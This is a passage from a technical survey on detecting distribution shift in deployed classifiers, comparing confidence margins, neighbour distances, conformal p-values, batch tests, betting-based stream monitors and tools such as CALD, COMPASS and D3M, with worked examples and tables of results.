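Suppose the classifier puts its boundary at x₁ = 0.05 instead of 0, so that it mislabels the 2.0% of normal inputs that lie between the two lines. When the spread falls to a third of its normal value, more inputs lie in that gap and the error rate rises to 6.0%. The margin monitor's flag rate also triples, as it should. The neighbour monitor raises no alarm despite the new errors, which are all on well-supported inputs.

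Suppose the classifier has learned a slightly tilted boundary, x₁ = 0.05x₂. It mislabels 1.6% of normal inputs, which is easy to overlook in testing. After a mean shift of 4 along the boundary, the tilted line is about 0.2 away from the true one where most inputs lie, and the error rate rises to 7.9%. The margin monitor's flag rate barely changes, from 5% to 4.9%. The neighbour monitor gives the useful warning here, because the training data contained too few examples in that region to determine where the boundary lies.

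The confidence margin is better at predicting errors when many inputs fall near a decision boundary that is roughly correct, while distance to neighbouring training examples is better when the classifier is extrapolating beyond its training data.

### Shifts with the same mean and covariance

The distribution of inputs can shift while its mean and variance stay the same. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compares distributions with the same mean and covariance but different shapes, such as a filled ball and a hollow shell.

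In the two-feature example, one such shift spreads all the deployment inputs evenly around a circle of radius √2 about the centre. Their mean is still 0, each feature still has standard deviation 1, and the features are still uncorrelated, but no inputs come from the middle or the edge any more. The neighbour monitor flags none of them, because √2 is well inside its alarm radius, and the margin monitor flags 2.8%. Both flag rates fall, so neither monitor signals a shift.

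Neighbour distance does better when the hole is in the training data. In another of Kaleche's examples, one dataset is a ring whose points have radii spread evenly between 0.30 and 1. A filled disc of radius 0.96 has the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments (averages of products of four coordinates). If the ring is the training set and the disc is the deployment data, about 9% of deployment inputs land in the hole, whose centre is 0.30 from the nearest training example. With 10,000 training examples, the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour elsewhere is usually below 0.1, so these inputs stand out clearly.

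Kaleche also proves a limit on tests that compare moments. For data scaled to roughly unit size, a polynomial test needs a degree of at least log(1/f)/(2ε) to certify a detail of width ε that holds a share f of the data. A detail of width 0.05 with 1% of the data would need a degree of about 46, while the mean and covariance only go up to degree 2. The limit does not apply to non-polynomial tests, such as neighbour distances.

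### What changes with more features

A two-dimensional example makes mean shifts look easier to detect than they are in high dimensions. With d independent standard normal features, the squared radius has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). A mean shift of length 4 adds 16 to the mean squared radius, whatever d is. That increase is 8 standard deviations in two dimensions but only a quarter of a standard deviation in 2,048 dimensions.

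| Number of features | Flagged by neighbours after a mean shift of 4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 2,048 | 8% |

The confidence margin is unlikely to detect a shift in a random direction. If the shift has length 4, it typically moves an input only about 4/√d toward or away from the decision boundary, or 0.09 in 2,048 dimensions.

Changes in spread become easier to detect with more dimensions, because every feature contributes to them. A 10% increase in the standard deviation of every feature raises the neighbour monitor's flag rate to only 8% in two dimensions, but to almost 100% in 2,048. These figures assume that distance rises steadily with radius, which requires far more training data in high dimensions. They also assume that the features vary independently, which real feature vectors rarely do, so the middle row of the table is probably more realistic than the last.

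### Familiar inputs in new proportions

Reweighting is harder for both monitors to detect because each input still resembles training examples. For example, the training data could instead form four tight clusters of equal size, centred at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). The boundary is still x₁ = 0, so the clusters on the right belong to class A and those on the left to class B. In deployment, the share of inputs from the two clusters with x₂ near −2 rises from 50% to 90%.

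Neither score's distribution changes, because reflecting the plane top to bottom swaps the upper and lower clusters but leaves |x₁| and the density of the training data unchanged. Inputs from a lower cluster therefore have the same distribution of margins and neighbour distances as inputs from an upper one. The proportion of inputs the classifier assigns to each class doesn't change either, because the inputs are still split evenly between left and right. A two-sided test on any of these quantities would not detect the shift, even with a million inputs.

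The identities of the neighbours do change, with the share of searches that return examples from the lower clusters rising from 50% in training to 90% in deployment. With 100 independent inputs, the standard error at 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05, so 90% is 8 standard errors away. Smaller changes take more data to detect. A rise from 50% to 55% is only 1 standard error with 100 inputs, and it takes 900 inputs to reach 3. Consecutive video frames would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent inputs.

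Before running this check, an operator has to divide the training set into groups, either by recorded attributes such as the hospital or by clustering the feature vectors. An operator could also detect the change without neighbour search, because the average of x₂ moves from 0 to −1.6, which is nearly 8 standard errors if each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5. But with neighbour search, the operator can look at the retrieved examples and see what has become more common.

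The four clusters were deliberately symmetrical, but real groups seldom are. If the lower clusters hold only 10% of the training data, their examples lie farther apart. At a threshold that flags 5% of all normal inputs, the neighbour monitor then flags 2.8% of inputs from the upper clusters and 25% from the lower ones. If the lower clusters' share of inputs rises from 10% to 90%, the overall flag rate rises from 5% to 23%. Neighbour distance can therefore detect a reweighting towards rare inputs, while one towards common inputs lowers the flag rate.

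Label shift between symmetrical clusters also leaves both scores unchanged. If more inputs come from the left-hand clusters and fewer from the right-hand ones, class B becomes more common, but the distributions of margins and distances stay the same. Counting the predicted classes detects this shift.

### Why a visible reweighting may be harmless

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give an exact formula for how much accuracy a shift costs. Let r(x, y) be the ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y), which measures how much more common a labelled input has become. If deployment contains nothing that was impossible in training, then

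loss of accuracy = average over P of (r − 1) × error,

where the error is 1 if the classifier gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Inputs that the classifier labels correctly contribute nothing, however much more or less common they become.

If the classifier in the example with four equal clusters gets 2% of the upper inputs wrong and 20% of the lower ones, perhaps because the lower images are blurred, its overall error rate is 11%. When the lower share rises to 90%, r is 0.2 for upper inputs and 1.8 for lower ones, and accuracy falls by 0.5 × (−0.8) × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.20, or 7.2 percentage points. When the upper share rises to 90%, accuracy improves by 7.2 points. In both cases, the retrieval count is 8 standard errors from its expected value without a shift. The count measures the size of the reweighting, but determining whether the reweighting lowers accuracy requires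 labels or a good estimate of the error rate in each group.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Suppose the input distribution stays the same and only the correct labels change. In the two-feature example, the true boundary might rotate by 90 degrees, from x₁ = 0 to x₂ = 0. The classifier still uses the old boundary, so it is wrong half the time. If A and B swap places instead, it is wrong every time. In both cases, the two monitors still flag 5% of inputs.

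No monitor can do better without deployment labels, because its output would depend only on the incoming inputs, the trained network, the stored training data and perhaps some random numbers. The change in labelling affects none of these. If Q(X) = P(X), the output has the same distribution before and after the change, so the probability of an alarm stays at the false alarm rate. This remains true with a larger batch, a better representation or several combined scores.

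The argument fails if the inputs change at the same time, as they often do. Radiologists who adopt a stricter rule for pneumonia might also start ordering a different kind of scan, and a monitor could detect the new scans but not the new rule itself.

With labels for some deployment inputs, the two kinds of change can be separated. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, pools equal numbers of old and new examples and trains two classifiers to guess which dataset each example came from. One classifier uses only the input x, and the other uses x together with its label y. If Z stands for the dataset, then

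I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right measures the change in the inputs. The second measures how much the label adds once the input is known, and the difference between the two classifiers' losses on held-out data estimates it.

When the boundary rotates by 90 degrees, the first term is zero and the second is half its maximum of ln 2, because half the inputs have a new label. In a test on Covertype, a dataset of forest types on plots of land, Oda swapped two easily confused classes in a region holding 22% of the data. The measures based on inputs did not change, while the estimate that used labels was 9 standard errors from zero.

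Even with labels, a large change in the inputs can hide a change in the labelling, because old and new labels can be compared only where the two datasets have similar inputs. The two terms cannot add up to more than ln 2, and when the datasets barely overlap, the first term is close to that limit, so the second must be small. After a mean shift of 4 in the two-feature example, the second term can reach only about 9% of its maximum, even if every label has been reversed.

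Oda also tested a version that estimates the second term from nearest neighbours. The task was to tell pairs of datasets with changed labels from pairs with changed inputs when all but two features were noise. The neighbour version separated them perfectly with up to 32 features, but its AUROC fell to 0.72 with 64 and to chance with 256. Adding data did not help within the range tested. A random forest stayed perfect up to 128 features, and gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, was still perfect with 256.

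### Measurements on tabular models

Nguyen and colleagues tested these limits on tabular foundation models. These models, such as TabPFN, are transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. They take a labelled table and new rows as a single input and predict the new rows' labels without further training on the user's data.

Their monitor, CALD, works on batches of 128 rows:

1. Set aside 128 labelled rows of normal data, called the anchor, and record the model's predictions for the incoming batch.
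2. Fine-tune the model's final layers for 50 steps with two goals: predict the anchor's labels correctly, and give low probability to the predictions recorded for the batch.
3. Measure the remaining loss on the anchor.
4. Raise an alarm if this loss is lower than in 95% of trials with batches of normal data.

The anchor loss stays high if the batch resembles the anchor, because the model has to unlearn on one set what it must keep on the other. If the batch is very different, these goals interfere less and the loss falls. To first order, the interference is a sum over pairs of anchor and batch rows. Each term contains the inner product of the pair's feature vectors, which also appears in representer values.

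CALD needs labels for the anchor but not for the batch, so it cannot detect pure concept shift. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues permuted the class labels of the evaluation data in ten datasets and left the inputs alone. In a separate test they changed the class proportions, which is label shift. Here are the AUROC values for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift |
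|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Bank marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Diabetes readmission | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 77 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |
| Heart disease | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |

On nine of the ten datasets, AUROC under concept shift stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. The exception was Covertype, where the experiment sampled rows separately for each class, so relabelling them slightly changed the mixture of inputs, and CALD detected that change. The experiment used only two random seeds, but the outcome follows from the argument above, so the experiment mainly confirms that the implementation works as intended.

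The high baseline on heart disease came from an oddity in how the normal data were divided. A detector's result under shift should therefore be compared with its own result under no shift rather than with 0.5.

Label shift was detectable on seven datasets, with AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00. It was nearly undetectable on bank marketing and diabetes readmission, where the two classes have similar inputs, so changing their proportions hardly changes the inputs as a whole.

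#### Confidence and distance on real changes

Nguyen and colleagues also compared CALD with simpler scores on changes that occur in real data. These are the results for their seven tabular datasets, averaged over ten seeds. The confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, and the neighbour score is the average distance to the five nearest training rows. Each score's threshold flags 5% of normal batches.

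| Change | Change in accuracy | Batches flagged by confidence | Batches flagged by neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: men to women | +9.5 points | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes: emergency to planned admissions | +2.3 | 36% | 100% |
| Credit: university to graduate school | −2.8 | 45% | 100% |
| Income: one US state to another | −3.1 | 47% | 77% |
| Bank marketing: before to after September 2008 | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
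| Heart disease: Cleveland to Hungary | −15.6 | 74% | 99% |
| Forest cover: low to high elevation | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Neighbour distance detected nearly every change, including those with little or no effect on accuracy. This fits the two-feature example, where a move along the boundary triggers the neighbour monitor whether or not it causes errors. Confidence was more selective, but it missed a quarter of the heart disease batches.

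In the first row, confidence raised an alarm every time, even though accuracy had improved. The paper sets the direction of each simple score so that its AUROC is at least 0.5, which means an alarm may indicate unusually high confidence. That is probably what happened here, since a separate check for a fall in confidence never raised an alarm on this dataset. An operator watching only for low confidence would, correctly, have seen no alarm.

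The separate check deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It subtracts the model's average top probability on the batch from the average probability it gives to correct labels on normal data. Nguyen and colleagues propose it as an addition to CALD, to suppress alarms about harmless shifts. Their comparison covers 15 datasets, including the seven above and several made from image or text features, and uses one fixed learning rate for CALD:

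| Monitor | Correctly silent on harmless shifts | Correctly alarmed on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 50% | 80% |
| Fall in confidence alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both must agree | 83% | 77% |

Averaged over the datasets, the simple fall in confidence gave more correct alarms and fewer false ones than CALD. Requiring both signals before raising an alarm prevented a few false alarms but lost a fifth of the correct ones.

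TabPFN's confidence falls as inputs move far from the labelled rows, whereas in the two-feature example confidence rises as inputs move away from the boundary. TabPFN compares each new row with the labelled rows through attention, which takes weighted averages. When no labelled row resembles the new one, the weights become nearly equal, so the prediction approaches the same average answer for every distant row. The theory behind this covers only a single attention layer and extremely distant inputs, but the same pattern appears in the forest data. At high elevation, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, averaged 1.48, against a maximum of 1.95 for seven equally likely classes.

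CALD itself responds to harmless changes if they are large enough. In an artificial test with two features, Nguyen and colleagues moved the inputs along the class boundary, as in the example above, and accuracy did not change. A move of 0.7 standard deviations left AUROC near chance, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 triggered alarms.

### Shift types and scores

In the table below, D marks a result derived from the two-feature or four-cluster example, or from the general argument about labels. M marks a result that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The derived entries for margin and distance apply to one-sided alarms on single inputs, and all the measured entries apply to batches. "Retrieved groups" means counting, across a batch, which groups of training examples the neighbours come from.

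| Shift | Margin or confidence | Neighbour distance | Retrieved groups | CALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift along the boundary | Missed (D) | Detected (D) | Detected (D) | Detected from 2.1 standard deviations (M) |
| Mean shift across the boundary | Missed, fewer alarms (D) | Detected (D) | Detected (D) | – |
| Larger spread | Missed, fewer alarms (D) | Detected (D) | Detected if groups separate centre from edge (D) | – |
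| Smaller spread | Partly detected (D) | Missed, fewer alarms (D) | Detected if groups separate centre from edge (D) | – |
| Reweighting of equally dense groups | Missed (D) | Missed (D) | Detected (D) | – |
| Reweighting towards rare groups | Missed (D) | Partly detected (D) | Detected (D) | – |
| Label shift | Missed (D) | Missed (D) | Detected (D) | Detected on 7 of 10 datasets (M) |
| Real tabular shifts, accuracy down by over 15 points | 74–100% flagged (M) | 99–100% flagged (M) | – | 71–100% flagged (M) |
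| Real tabular shifts, accuracy up or down by under 5 points | 36–100% flagged (M) | 77–100% flagged (M) | – | 2–100% flagged (M) |
| Concept shift, inputs unchanged | Missed (D) | Missed (D) | Missed (D) | Missed on 9 of 10 datasets (M) |

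## Turning scores into alarms

A neighbour distance of 0.45 or a margin of 1.3 means little until the operator knows how often normal inputs get such a score. The operator estimates this by scoring a *calibration set* of normal inputs that were not used to build the system. Single inputs, batches and endless streams then each need a different test, mainly because false alarms accumulate over repeated tests.

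### Single inputs

Suppose that high scores are suspicious (for the margin, reverse the sign). The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n normal inputs that are in neither the network's training data nor the reference set.
2. Score each of them with the monitor.
3. Score the new input and compute its *conformal p-value*, p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate.

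If 10 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 11/1000, or 0.011. That triggers an alarm at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. If that input is normal, and all orderings of the 1,000 inputs are equally likely (a condition called *exchangeability*), its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The probability of a p-value of 0.011 or less is then at most 1.1%. This limit on false alarms holds for any score, even one that can't distinguish shifted inputs from normal ones.

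The operator can store a single threshold. With 999 calibration scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 50th highest score, and any new score above it raises an alarm. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. The rate for any particular set varies around it, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 999 calibration inputs and 2.2 points for 99. With only 99 inputs, the true rate could easily be 2% or 9%.

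Training examples can't serve as the calibration set. An example in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so with k = 1 every calibration score would be zero and almost every new input would raise an alarm. Skipping the self-match fixes this, but the network has also been fitted to these examples, so it tends to give them larger margins than new inputs of the same kind and to place their feature vectors closer to others of the same class. Either effect makes the threshold too strict, so more than 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm.

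Near-copies cause the same problem. If one video frame is in the reference set and the next is in the calibration set, the distance between them is almost zero. All frames from one video, or all scans from one patient, should therefore go into the same set.

### Ten thousand inputs a day

At 10,000 normal inputs a day, a 5% false-alarm rate means 500 false alarms a day. If 20 unfamiliar inputs also arrive and the monitor flags 16 of them, only about 3% of its alarms are genuine. Lowering α to 0.1% cuts the false alarms to 10 a day, but this requires at least 999 calibration inputs, because the smallest possible p with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1). The monitor will also miss more of the 20 unfamiliar inputs.

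The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most αi/m, and flags the first i inputs. The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, but *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* notes that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence.

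The procedure needs a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For 10,000 inputs and α = 10%, a p-value that size passes only at rank 100 or beyond, so the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. Twenty aeroplanes among 10,000 pet photographs would go unflagged, however strange they looked. To flag a single input, the operator would need at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

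### Comparing an input with similar ones

A single threshold treats all inputs as one population, but a bank transaction can be common overall and still very unusual for a particular group of customers. Localized p-values address this by giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new one, much as the local outlier factor compares an input with its neighbours.

The data-enhanced method in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* first gives each incoming input a weighted rank, the share of the total weight that belongs to calibration inputs that score at least as high. This rank is not a valid p-value, so the method also ranks every calibration input this way and applies the ordinary p-value formula to the ranks. The weighting leaves few calibration inputs with much influence, so the method adds the incoming inputs to the pool, with adjusted weights because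 some may be anomalous.

In a test on hourly bicycle rentals, the researchers raised 10% of the counts and allowed a false discovery rate of 20%. With one of their two scores, the method found 57% of the altered counts, compared with 26% for ordinary conformal p-values. In a simulation, the share of anomalies found fell from 76% when they made up a fifth of the inputs to 12% when they made up a tenth.

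### Testing a batch

A batch test compares many incoming inputs with many calibration inputs.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares two sets of numbers, such as margins or neighbour distances. For each value, it computes the share of each set at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With a very large calibration set, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.136 for 100 incoming inputs, or about 0.043 for 1,000. The test is two-sided, so it can detect a contraction.

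For feature vectors, the operator can run one such test per feature and divide α by the number of features (the *Bonferroni correction*). With 2,048 features and α = 5%, at least one p-value must fall below 0.000024 to raise an alarm.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole vectors at once. It uses a similarity that falls with distance, such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), and computes

average similarity within the batch + average similarity within the calibration set − 2 × average similarity between them.

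The result is near zero when the two sets have the same distribution. To judge whether a value is large, the operator compares it with the values obtained by repeatedly shuffling the inputs between the two sets. A *nearest-neighbour two-sample test* can use the same shuffling. It pools equal numbers of old and new inputs and measures how often an input's neighbours come from its own set, which is about half the time when there is no shift.

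The operator can also test whether the searches are retrieving different training examples than usual. Suppose the training set has four groups, and in normal use each supplies the nearest neighbour for 25% of inputs. In a batch of 200, the counts are 70, 50, 45 and 35 instead of 50 each. The *chi-squared statistic* adds up (observed − expected)²/expected, which gives (400 + 0 + 25 + 225)/50 = 13. The 5% limit for four groups is 7.8, so the change is significant. But if the 25% figures came from only 200 calibration inputs, accounting for their uncertainty would reduce the statistic to 6.2, which is not significant. The test counts only each input's nearest neighbour because the 50 neighbours of one input are not 50 independent observations.

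#### An early comparison of batch tests

Rabanser and colleagues compared such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise, rotated, shifted and enlarged images, made adversarial changes, and removed examples of one class. They varied the strength of most changes and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, with five random splits of the data. These are the shares of simulated shifts that each test detected at the 5% level:

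| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted classes, chi-squared test | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Raw pixels, one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per value | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained to tell old from new | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

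The network's own outputs worked best overall, even though confidence often misses unfamiliar inputs. These tests compare the whole distribution of every class probability, so unusually high confidence also counts as evidence of a shift. The simple tests did about as well as MMD despite the severe Bonferroni correction.

The averages combine very different detection rates for different shifts. With 20 images, the best test always detected a batch that contained only zeros, some of them distorted. When zeros became rarer, it detected 7% of shifts with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. It detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs may suit such shifts better. Each rate for one kind of shift appears to rest on about 30 trials, so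 small differences between rates are unreliable. The comparison did not include neighbour distances.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

An operator who tests one batch a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if the data don't change. Recent monitors avoid this by treating detection as a betting game. A player starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. If the data haven't changed, no strategy makes a profit on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

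Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, start a new game at every input, since the change could begin at any time. The total wealth M follows the rule

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λr_t),

where λ sets the size of the bet. The return r_t is the value of some function f on the new input minus its average on the calibration set. An alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α. If the average of f were exact, a stream without a shift would run for at least 1/α inputs on average before a false alarm.

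For example, let f be 1 if an input's neighbour distance exceeds a limit fixed in advance and 0 otherwise, and suppose that 5% of normal inputs exceed it. With λ = 0.5, an input above the limit multiplies the wealth by 1.475, and any other input multiplies it by 0.975. These factors average 1 on normal data. At 10,000 inputs a day, a threshold of M = 10,000 allows at most about one false alarm a day, and M = 300,000 allows about one a month. If half the inputs start to exceed the limit, the wealth typically reaches 10,000 after roughly 40 inputs and 300,000 after roughly 60, so reducing false alarms thirtyfold adds only about 20 inputs of delay.

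The player may also change f between bets, as long as each choice uses only earlier inputs and not the calibration set. For example, a player who notices that recent photographs in a stream look blurred might start betting on blur. Zhou and colleagues found that such adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level on three real streams, including data from software that drafts clinical notes.

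Their guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, although 30 calibration inputs were enough in their experiments. Using 30 would be risky for the 5% limit above, because the standard error of the estimated share would be about 4 percentage points, and any error in that estimate would affect every later bet.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, turns the two-classifier method for separating covariate shift from concept shift into a monitor. Each alarm comes with a diagnosis, which can also be "incomparable" if old and new inputs barely overlap. Delaying the labels by 1,000 inputs delayed the concept-shift alarms by the same amount. In simulated streams, a version that repeated its tests as data arrived detected all 30 shifts and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 9%. A betting version also raised no false alarms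 but took about 20% longer to detect shifts.

Oda also tested a reimplementation of WATCH, a 2025 monitor that bets on conformal p-values. This version used neighbour distance to monitor the inputs. It detected covariate shifts after 55 to 103 inputs, compared with 500 to 1,650 for Oda's monitor across the different shifts. But WATCH's check for concept shift missed three of five changes in a classification threshold. Its false alarms were also hard to control, and two of five unchanged streams triggered alarms at every alarm threshold tried.

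### Where the data changed

After a batch triggers an alarm, the operator will want to know which inputs changed. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbourhoods to find them. It compares recordings of self-driving cars from different weeks or regions, summarising each 10- to 15-second recording as 64 numbers.

They first train a classifier to guess which of two datasets a recording comes from. If its accuracy on held-out data is a, then 2(a − ½) estimates how much the datasets differ in ways the classifier can detect, where 0 means no detectable difference and 1 means complete separation. Accuracy was about 53% when the datasets came from different weeks in the same region and 66.5% when they came from different regions.

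The classifier's accuracy is useful because it reflects the size of a change, which a p-value may not show. In a simulation with 60 to 80 random shuffles per test, a local change and a much larger global one both got the smallest possible p-value, 0.012, but the classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the local change and 64.9% for the global one.

If the difference is clear but not too large, the method pools equal numbers of recordings from both datasets and counts how many of each recording's k nearest neighbours come from the new one. Without a local change, this count should behave like the number of heads in k coin tosses. If 35 of 50 neighbours are new, the two-sided p-value is about 0.007. The method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values and merges overlapping neighbourhoods. It skips this neighbour test when accuracy is well above 60%, because almost every neighbourhood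 would look unusual.

In the weekly data, the neighbourhoods pointed to more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the cars. An engineer can act on findings like these much more easily than on a p-value for the whole batch.

The locations of the changed regions depend heavily on the representation, though. With 128 numbers per recording instead of 64, the global test still detected the shift every time, but the local test found no changed regions. With 10 numbers, the local test found scattered regions that hardly overlapped with the original ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that 64 is the best compromise, but they measured overlap against the 64-number version, so that version was bound to score best. The coin-toss calculation is also approximate, because neighbouring recordings share many neighbours.

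### Trusted, caution or unsupported

Neighbour distance shows whether the training data contains similar inputs, and model uncertainty shows whether the prediction is stable. *COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026) combines the two into one verdict. The system recommends settings for supercomputer jobs, such as the number of processors, but the same rule could work for a classifier.

For each proposed setting, COMPASS computes the average distance to the 20 nearest training examples. It also trains five models on slightly different versions of the data and computes the variance of their predictions. It then ranks both numbers against those of held-out examples:

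| Distance is higher than | Variance is higher than | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99% of held-out examples | Any share | Unsupported |
| 95–99% | Any share | Caution |
| 95% or less | More than 95% | Caution |
| 95% or less | 95% or less | Trusted |

The system checks distance first because five models can give similar wrong answers far from the training data. For a classifier, an operator could use the margin instead of the variance. A photo of an aeroplane would be labelled unsupported, even with a large margin, if its features lay far from those of cats and dogs, and an ordinary pet close to the decision boundary would get a caution. "Trusted" means only that neither check found a problem, so the terrier half behind a sofa, which the pet app confidently calls a cat, would still pass.

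The limits also determine the workload. On normal inputs, 1% of verdicts are "unsupported" and between 4% and 9% are "caution", depending on how often the two warnings coincide. At 10,000 inputs a day, that is 100 unsupported verdicts and 400 to 900 cautions.

COMPASS also lists the training examples that support a setting. By default, it includes only those of the 20 neighbours that are closer than a strict limit. In one published example, a trusted setting has more than 380 supporting examples, even though its average neighbour distance is higher than that of 91% of held-out examples. The default rule cannot produce this result, because it counts at most 20 examples, and if all 20 were within the strict limit, the average distance would be among the lowest 5%. Lahiry and colleagues let users change these defaults, so an operator should check what such a count includes before relying on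 it.

### Checking coverage before deployment

Operators can look for poorly supported regions before the first alarm by computing *blind-spot mass*, which Pal and colleagues define as

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states x with fewer than τ training examples.

Overall accuracy is then

(1 − B) · accuracy on supported states + B · accuracy on the rest.

If B is 0.2 and accuracy is 95% on well-supported states and 60% on the others, overall accuracy is 88%. Improving the model on well-supported states could raise overall accuracy to at most 92%, so collecting data for the other states may help more.

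A risk-weighted version can show where to collect data first. One dataset of movements recorded by wearable sensors has 307 examples of walking and 122 each of forward and backward falls. With τ = 150, walking is supported but neither kind of fall is. Pal and colleagues give falls the highest weight because missing one has serious consequences.

B stays the same or rises as the operator divides the states more finely. In a public dataset of 1,533 movement recordings, defining states by activity alone gave 14 states, while adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. The published figures use each state's share of the sample as its probability. This gives a state with no examples an estimated probability of zero, so the calculation leaves out the worst blind spots, which the Good–Turing estimate would include.

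Images have no natural list of states, so an operator could use neighbour distance to measure poor coverage in a similar way, as the share of held-out images with fewer than τ training examples within a chosen distance.

### Correlated inputs and outdated calibration sets

Frames from one video, scans of one patient and readings from one sensor are not independent. If an odd object stays in view for 20 seconds at 30 frames a second, a monitor that scores each frame separately can raise 600 alarms about it. Calibration is also less reliable, because 10,000 frames from 20 videos may provide little more information than 20 independent examples.

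Batch tests produce too many false alarms for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 frames show 100 scenes, with ten nearly identical frames each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit for 1,000 independent inputs is 0.043, but the statistic varies about as much as it would for 100 independent inputs, where the limit is 0.136. Many normal batches will therefore exceed 0.043. To avoid this, the operator can use one frame per scene, or shuffle whole scenes instead of frames when computing p-values.

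The bicycle data show a mild version of this problem. An older localized method had false discovery rates of 21% and 24% against a target of 20%, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* attributes the excess to dependence over time. The data-enhanced method stayed below 17%. Rabanser and colleagues left shift detection in correlated streams as an open problem, and the betting monitor of Zhou and colleagues also assumes independent inputs.

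A calibration set can also become outdated. If it contains only summer photographs, normal winter ones may raise alarms. Replacing old calibration inputs with recent ones prevents this but, as with the reference set, can hide a slow shift. Retraining the network also requires recalibration.

Only one of the mismatches simulated for the data-enhanced method, a smaller variance in the shifted variable, tended to raise the false discovery rate. This may be due to the simulation's design, in which normal data vary most when the shifted variable is near zero and less as it moves away in either direction. A smaller variance therefore concentrates new inputs where large deviations are normal, so a threshold based on the whole calibration set wrongly flags more of them as anomalies. If normal variation instead grew away from zero, a larger variance would probably cause the false alarms, so operators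 should not assume that a smaller variance is always the dangerous case.

### Alarms for harmless shifts

Responding to a correct alarm can still waste effort if the shift does no damage. Oda measured this by retraining a model after every alarm. Retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one kind of stream when the labelling rule had changed. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

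A small number of labels can help separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then checked the original model's accuracy on the inputs that looked most typical of the new data. This needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample would.

D3M, a monitor that Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, introduced, tries to ignore harmless shifts without any deployment labels. Its network produces a probability distribution over each input's logits instead of fixed values. The monitor then works as follows:

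1. Draw many alternative sets of predictions for a batch of normal held-out inputs.
2. Compute how often each set disagrees with the network's usual predictions, and keep the highest rate.
3. Repeat this for many normal batches to find out how high that rate usually gets.
4. Do the same for each incoming batch, and raise an alarm if its rate exceeds, say, 90% of the normal ones.

D3M raises an alarm only if a shift moves inputs to where plausible versions of the model disagree. Unlike a neighbour search, it doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are private medical records.

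The paper tested it on three shifts that reduce accuracy: heart disease patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and tissue images from different hospitals. These are the shares of 50-input batches that triggered an alarm, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Monitor | Heart disease | New CIFAR-10 | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
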